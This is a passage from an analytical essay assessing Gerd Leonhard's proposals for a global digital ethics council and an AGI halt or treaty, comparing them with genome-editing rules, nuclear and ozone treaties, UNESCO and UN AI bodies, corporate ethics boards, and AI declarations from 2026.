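Genome editing and cloning are the weakest evidence for a treaty, because no global treaty covers either. The United Nations began work on a convention against human cloning in 2001. Nearly all governments opposed using cloning to produce babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but the US Congress debated a federal ban several times without enacting one. Cloning also often fails in animals, and most would-be parents have little reason to want it, so biology and weak demand may explain the absence of cloned people as much as restraint does.

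Dozens of countries ban heritable editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on. A 1997 Council of Europe convention also forbids it and binds the roughly thirty states that ratified it, which do not include Britain or Germany. Leonhard told Müller that treating disease with these methods usually makes sense, that breeding a "superbaby" is forbidden, and that standards, laws or social contracts separate the two. His description is broadly true in many countries.

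Not everyone followed the rules. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Chinese government guidelines already forbade such pregnancies, but the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

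One could call that a success for the norm, since scientists around the world condemned He and China tightened its law. But the case gives much less support to a ban on AGI. A gene-editing rule can survive a violation that affects three children. Leonhard thinks there may be no recovery from a failed attempt at AGI, and one of his 2024 slides reads "No second chance". If he is right, it is not enough to enforce a ban after one determined team has broken it.

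He has also changed his mind about what this precedent shows. In 2018, he and Renner listed human genome engineering among the technologies that still needed binding rules, and in 2021 he wanted a new non-proliferation treaty for it. By 2026 he was citing genome engineering as an example of a pause that worked, although governments had adopted no such treaty.

### Can advice prepare a treaty?

The NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol are binding agreements that governments negotiated, but the council that Leonhard and Renner described in 2018 would publish recommendations. A reader could accept everything Leonhard says about those treaties and still see no reason to set up a council of philosophers and artists.

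Renner and Leonhard's reply is that the recommendations "could then form the basis for multinational and global agreements." The history of the ozone layer supports them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, and scientists spent the next thirteen years measuring the problem and advising governments before the protocol was ready to sign. Genome editing also supports them, because much of the restraint in that field comes from professional norms and national laws, which an ethics council could influence without any power to compel.

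Early nuclear history is less encouraging. In 1946, a group of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed putting the most dangerous nuclear work under international control. The American envoy Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union blocked it. The IAEA did not open until 1957. The advisers understood the technology well but could not make the United States and the Soviet Union trust each other.

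In both cases the useful advice was also largely technical. Governments needed to know how quickly CFCs broke down and which steps in making a bomb inspectors could monitor. A statement that technology should serve human flourishing would not have given them this information. Leonhard's council would include scientists, so it could give technical advice, but his fifteen prohibitions do not provide it. To prepare an AGI treaty, the council would have to define AGI precisely enough for inspectors to recognise a project heading towards it.

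### From shared values to a halt

Leonhard's demands became stricter as AI improved. In 2021, he asked for binding standards "starting with an international memorandum on AGI." A memorandum is usually not binding, so he may have meant a moratorium. In *My new film LookUpNow!* (2023), he announced the first edition of "Look Up Now", which included a segment on the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. His 2024 slides were titled "HALT AGI ?". On an undated page of links, *HALT AGI!*, he calls for stopping AGI "until it's safe to proceed" and urges readers to sign a statement against superintelligence.

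By 2026, Leonhard was using the name "Mission Control for Humanity" for a global arrangement that would decide what AI may do, and who is in charge, before anyone considers building AGI. He calls this "our next NPT" moment. He says most other major technologies will need the same treatment, and gives quantum computing and nuclear fusion as examples, but doesn't explain what danger a fusion power station would pose. He also compares AGI to an asteroid on a collision course with civilisation. This comparison makes his case look weaker than it is, because AGI, unlike an asteroid, will arrive only if someone builds it.

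A halt on AGI "until it's safe" would need a body with the power to decide when that was. Such a body would be closer to the product reviewer Leonhard described at NetApp than to an advisory council. He does not say who it would be.

He also proposes a "Technocratic Oath", in which entrepreneurs, inventors and technology leaders would promise to design everything they create or bring to market to benefit people and the planet. An oath would be much quicker to introduce than a treaty. But doctors who break their professional duties can lose their licences, and Leonhard names no one who could penalise technologists for breaking the oath. Most founders would probably swear it sincerely, since few believe they are designing something harmful. By September, in *Gerd Leonhard's New Keynote on the AI Emergency Explained* (2026), he was certain that the leading laboratories "will not be regulating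 themselves", which gives little reason to expect a voluntary promise to work.

Leonhard put more weight on money in his most recent talk. In *Gerd Leonhard's Keynote on AI and the Human Future*, Leonhard (2026) reports telling a Barcelona audience in November that people can still decide where AI needs limits, and that if AI "owns" the work, all citizens must own some of the AI.

### If the great powers stay out

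Renner and Leonhard admitted in 2018 that the chances of the United States or China joining voluntary measures were "slim". In 2025 Müller asked Leonhard whether it was an illusion to expect agreement when the large states were rearming and had no interest in strict rules. Leonhard answered that the build-up of tanks and aircraft in Europe was probably temporary and that the real arms race was digital. He said everyone should understand that nobody would survive a race for superintelligence.

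Scher makes a similar argument in more detail. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else, so even a selfish government should want to stop. This is a good reason to sign a treaty if the government believes it. A government that expects to control its own system will see an advantage worth racing for, and one that fears its rival is cheating may race even if it accepts the argument.

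Leonhard doubts that people will believe it in time. He told Müller that it would probably take a major incident, such as a financial system that crashes for weeks, to change minds. In *Gerd Leonhard on CNNNews18 India* (2026), he predicted a disastrous AI event within six to twelve months, while insisting that he was not a "doomer". He thought such an event would also ruin the responsible company's share price, which gives companies their own reason to care about safety. He may well be right about how people change their minds. But he and Renner said in 2018 that the world could not afford to wait for another Hiroshima, and if he is right, it will probably wait for a major disaster before acting.

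Leonhard told Müller that he saw no institution except the United Nations that could organise a treaty, and that the UN might first have to be set up afresh. The ethicist Kirchschlaeger also looks to the UN, and argues for a new agency there in *Securing a Future for Humanity and the Planet in Times of "AI"* (2025). Two months after the interview, in *Gerd's talk on the Good / Bad Future* (2026), Leonhard instead called for Europe to come together and for "a new global alliance of trust" that does not depend on Washington. He said that the United States no longer led the effort towards a good future. He had also told Müller that a small country like Switzerland could set an example.

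The NPT gives this idea some support, because France and China joined only in 1992, 22 years after it came into force. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the most warheads, backed it from the start. In 2023, Backovsky and Bryson drew the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that the United States should lead on AI without monopolising the decisions.

A European alliance would have one strong source of leverage in ASML, a Dutch company that makes key machines for producing advanced chips. Europe could use it to restrict what others can build, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. But the alliance could not send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre without permission. Under Scher's treaty, a country that went ahead anyway would face measures ranging from sanctions to the destruction of its AI infrastructure.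 Leonhard has not said how far his alliance would go.

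## Has anything like the council come about?

Nobody appears to have founded an organisation called the Global Digital Ethics Council. In 2021, five years after the book, Leonhard was still describing a need for one and asked for more such bodies "regionally, nationally, internationally, and globally".

No existing institution is known to owe its origin to his proposal either. CORDIS covered his 2014 talk, and AIwire reported that he had discussed a review body with the European Commission, but this shows only that officials in Brussels listened to him. No founding document that cites his book, or official who credits him, has come to light. Some of the bodies that most resemble the council are also older than the book. Philosophers, UN agencies and data-protection officials were working on the same problem at the time, so a council like his could easily have appeared without his proposal.

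### The progress he counted

In January 2019, Leonhard was happy to see digital ethics "finally getting some traction" at Davos. Merkel had said that the spread of digital technology would require more international cooperation. Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, went further and said he would support "an overarching body that'll set standards on a whole range of things". Such a body would be fairly close to a global council, although Ramaphosa's stated priority was cybersecurity and he spoke of standards, not ethics.

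Leonhard also listed a "new digital deal" from the phone company Telefónica, a "digital declaration" from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, and an "ethical AI framework" from Singapore. He wrote that, whatever the name, the heart of the discussion was the creation of his council. But the first two were industry statements of principle, and Singapore's framework was a voluntary guide for companies that use AI. All three could fully succeed without a council. Leonhard was treating a general agreement that technology needs rules as support for one particular institution.

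In May 2021 he made the more specific claim that many countries, states and cities had started setting up similar bodies, "such as the EU's European Artificial Intelligence Board." The Board was still only a proposal, which the European Commission had made less than four weeks earlier in its draft of the AI Act. It did not start work until 2024. Each EU member state sends one government representative, and together they help the Commission and national authorities apply the Act consistently. Leonhard wanted a council of independent thinkers who would work out what the law should protect.

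He could have made a better comparison with the same Act's list of forbidden practices. Since February 2025 the EU has banned social scoring, for example, and the use of AI by employers to read workers' emotions from their faces or bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. A European company therefore could not use the warehouse headset to work out which employees were angry, however the right to remain natural is interpreted.

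### The nearest real bodies

Several international bodies resemble the council more closely. The table compares how far they reach, whether they deal with ethics, whether their members are independent of governments, which technologies they cover, and what power they have.

| Body | Reach | Ethical mandate | Independent members | Technologies | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's commission on ethics, COMEST (1998) | Global | Yes | Yes | Any | Advice |
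| European data protection supervisor's ethics group (2016–18) | EU | Yes | Yes | Digital | Advice |
| WHO committee on genome editing (2018–21) | Global | Partly | Yes | Genome editing | Advice |
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Global | Yes | No, governments adopted it | AI | Not binding |
| UN scientific panel on AI (2026) | Global | No, evidence only | Yes | AI, except military uses | Advice |
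| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2026) | Global | Partly | No | AI, except military uses | None |

The closest and oldest match is the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), which UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, set up in 1998. Its eighteen members include scientists, philosophers and lawyers, who serve as individuals and advise on whatever technology they think needs attention. This is more or less the council that Renner and Leonhard described twenty years later, except that theirs would also include artists.

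COMEST has also had some success by the route they had in mind. In 2019 it published a study on the ethics of AI, and UNESCO then asked 24 experts to draft an international text. Governments negotiated over the draft, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the final version in November 2021. Parts of it resemble Leonhard's fifteen prohibitions. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance and advises against handing life-and-death decisions to machines. UNESCO also adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997 and a recommendation on neurotechnology in 2025, which covers devices that read or alter brain activity. It has therefore produced a statement of values for each field that worried Leonhard in 2016.

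If the council's job was to write down basic values, UNESCO has already done much of it. But governments can adopt such a text without changing what they do. China accepted the passage on mass surveillance and still runs one of the largest surveillance systems in the world. The United States was not a UNESCO member when the others adopted the text. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

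The European group is a smaller example. ODBMS Industry Watch's *Defining global digital ethics standards* is an interview with Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data and advises on legislation. In December 2015, well before Leonhard's book came out, Buttarelli's office decided to set up an ethics advisory group, and it named six members the next month. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who is also a composer, so the group arguably included an artist. It published a report on digital ethics in January 2018 and then disbanded. The report discussed dignity and data rather than setting rules, but it helped start a debate among regulators.

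The World Health Organization's committee had a narrower subject and gave more practical advice. The WHO formed it in December 2018, weeks after He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins. By March 2019 the committee had concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible for the time being, and that July the head of the WHO told national regulators not to allow it. The committee also proposed a public registry of genome-editing trials and a way for scientists to report dangerous work. A general council might have taken much longer to reach such definite conclusions. But a committee on genome editing will not consider what happens when cheap sequencing is combined with AI, which was Leonhard's better reason for wanting a single council, and among these bodies only COMEST has the remit to do so.

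The UN's two new bodies are the most ambitious. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. António Guterres, the UN's Secretary-General, announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that the scientific panel's forty members had been appointed (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He added that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", much the same fear that Leonhard had about mission control. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) names the co-chairs as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

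The panel summarises research and does not tell governments what to do. It could therefore supply the technical evidence that Leonhard's drafts lack, but it has no mandate to decide what AI should be for. It launched its preliminary report on 1 July. UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports the panel's warning that AI could do catastrophic damage, either on its own or when used by people who mean harm.

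Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres said there that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" and complained that nobody had consented to it (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion of AI before (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Including them is probably the Dialogue's main achievement so far. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

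### What happened to ethics boards

Companies and governments have tried smaller versions of the council, and some failed quickly. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. One was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, mainly over her statements about transgender people, and another member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

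Google's council collapsed over the company's attempt to include a conservative. This is awkward for Renner and Leonhard, who wanted members from across the political spectrum. A global council would have to include people who disagree much more than Google's advisers did.

The American company Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its board for longer. The board advised Axon in 2019 not to put face recognition on its cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine members, most of the board, resigned, and Axon paused the project.

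Both sides can cite this case. Axon ignored its advisers as soon as it had a strong enough reason to. But the advisers kept face recognition off its cameras for several years, and the publicity from their resignations helped stop the drones. In December 2025, however, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. The members who had objected most strongly had left long before then.

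The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a more general complaint about official boards in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He had sat since 2018 on the group of 52 experts that advised the European Commission on AI, which had just published its guidelines. By his count, only four of the members were ethicists, while industry had many more seats. Metzinger and a colleague had spent months drafting a list of "red lines", things Europe should never do with AI, such as building weapons that kill on their own or scoring citizens. Other members objected to the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and the final text used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies organise and fund ethical debates to look responsible while they delay laws that would constrain them.

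The charge fits a council like Leonhard's rather well. It would produce recommendations, companies would welcome them, and politicians could point to the council when asked why there was no law. Leonhard's second list would also be an obvious target for the same kind of editing, since "we shall not" is a prohibition, like a red line. His preferred members would offer some protection, because they are philosophers and authors with no company representatives among them, the opposite of the mix in Metzinger's group.

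Yet Metzinger also thought the guidelines were the best anyone had produced so far, and they have had more effect than his complaint suggests. The Commission built on them when it wrote the AI Act, and one of his red lines, social scoring, became illegal throughout the EU about six years after the guidelines were published. The Act exempts military systems, so it does not cover his other red line, on weapons.

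Britain has an older and stronger example. In 1982, four years after the first IVF birth, the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee of doctors, lawyers and others on what the law should allow. Its members disagreed about the moral status of the embryo, but recommended that researchers not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days, and that a public authority license the work. Parliament enacted both recommendations in 1990. The limit was partly arbitrary, but researchers could follow it and inspectors could check it.

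Warnock's committee had a parliament ready to turn its advice into law, while Google's council did not. That matters more than the eminence of the members, who tend to be the same people anyway. Floridi sat on the European supervisor's group, Metzinger's expert group and Google's short-lived council. Bryson, who later defended the IAEA as a model for AI, was also on Google's council. Leonhard's proposal to start nationally looks sensible because a parliament can back a national council but not a global one.

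### The position in late 2026

World leaders now talk about AI far more than they did when Leonhard's book was new. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), three of them raised concerns about it at the UN General Assembly in 2017, compared with 135 in September. They also issued several competing declarations that autumn.

On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out that France did not sign. Nine days later, Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported that American technology companies had signed an accord they called "morally binding". The accord resembles Leonhard's Technocratic Oath and has the same weakness.

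France then issued a declaration of its own. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers, on 9 November: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral) and four civil society groups. They agreed to build a common framework for testing advanced models, publish the non-sensitive findings, and comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Two weeks later President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

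The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French and Canadian governments also published slightly different texts. In the French version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signers agree on the urgency of "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. The omission may be a mistake, but it matters because verification made the nuclear bargain credible.

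Guterres made his own appeal on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing the risks of AI, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and an AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), both reported that he wanted governments to develop the framework within a year. Beginning discussions is much easier than completing a framework in that time, and Guterres will not be in office to press for either because he leaves at the end of December.

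Leonhard's example of an attainable agreement, a ban on weapons that kill without human supervision, gives some idea of how long it might take. In 2023 Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty on such weapons by 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he was still urging the Security Council to launch the negotiations the day after Bridgetown.

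The most practical ideas at Bridgetown were conditions on sales and market entry. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted small countries to be able to cut off an AI model in an emergency, and wanted that ability to be "a condition of the sale". Macron argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. Governments could impose either condition without waiting for the United States or China, although Barbados is a small customer and would need larger ones to insist on the same terms.

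Britain wants to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on AI through the G20, the group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November. The compact has four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

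Burnham's central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", is close to Leonhard's fifth prohibition. The third part would also give experts outside the companies a job like the one Leonhard described at NetApp, if governments agree on who those experts are and what happens when they find a problem. The G20 has a clear advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus and its agreements are not binding, so either country could insist on a weaker text or ignore the final one. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Britain will have to persuade Washington that independent checks do not amount to central control.
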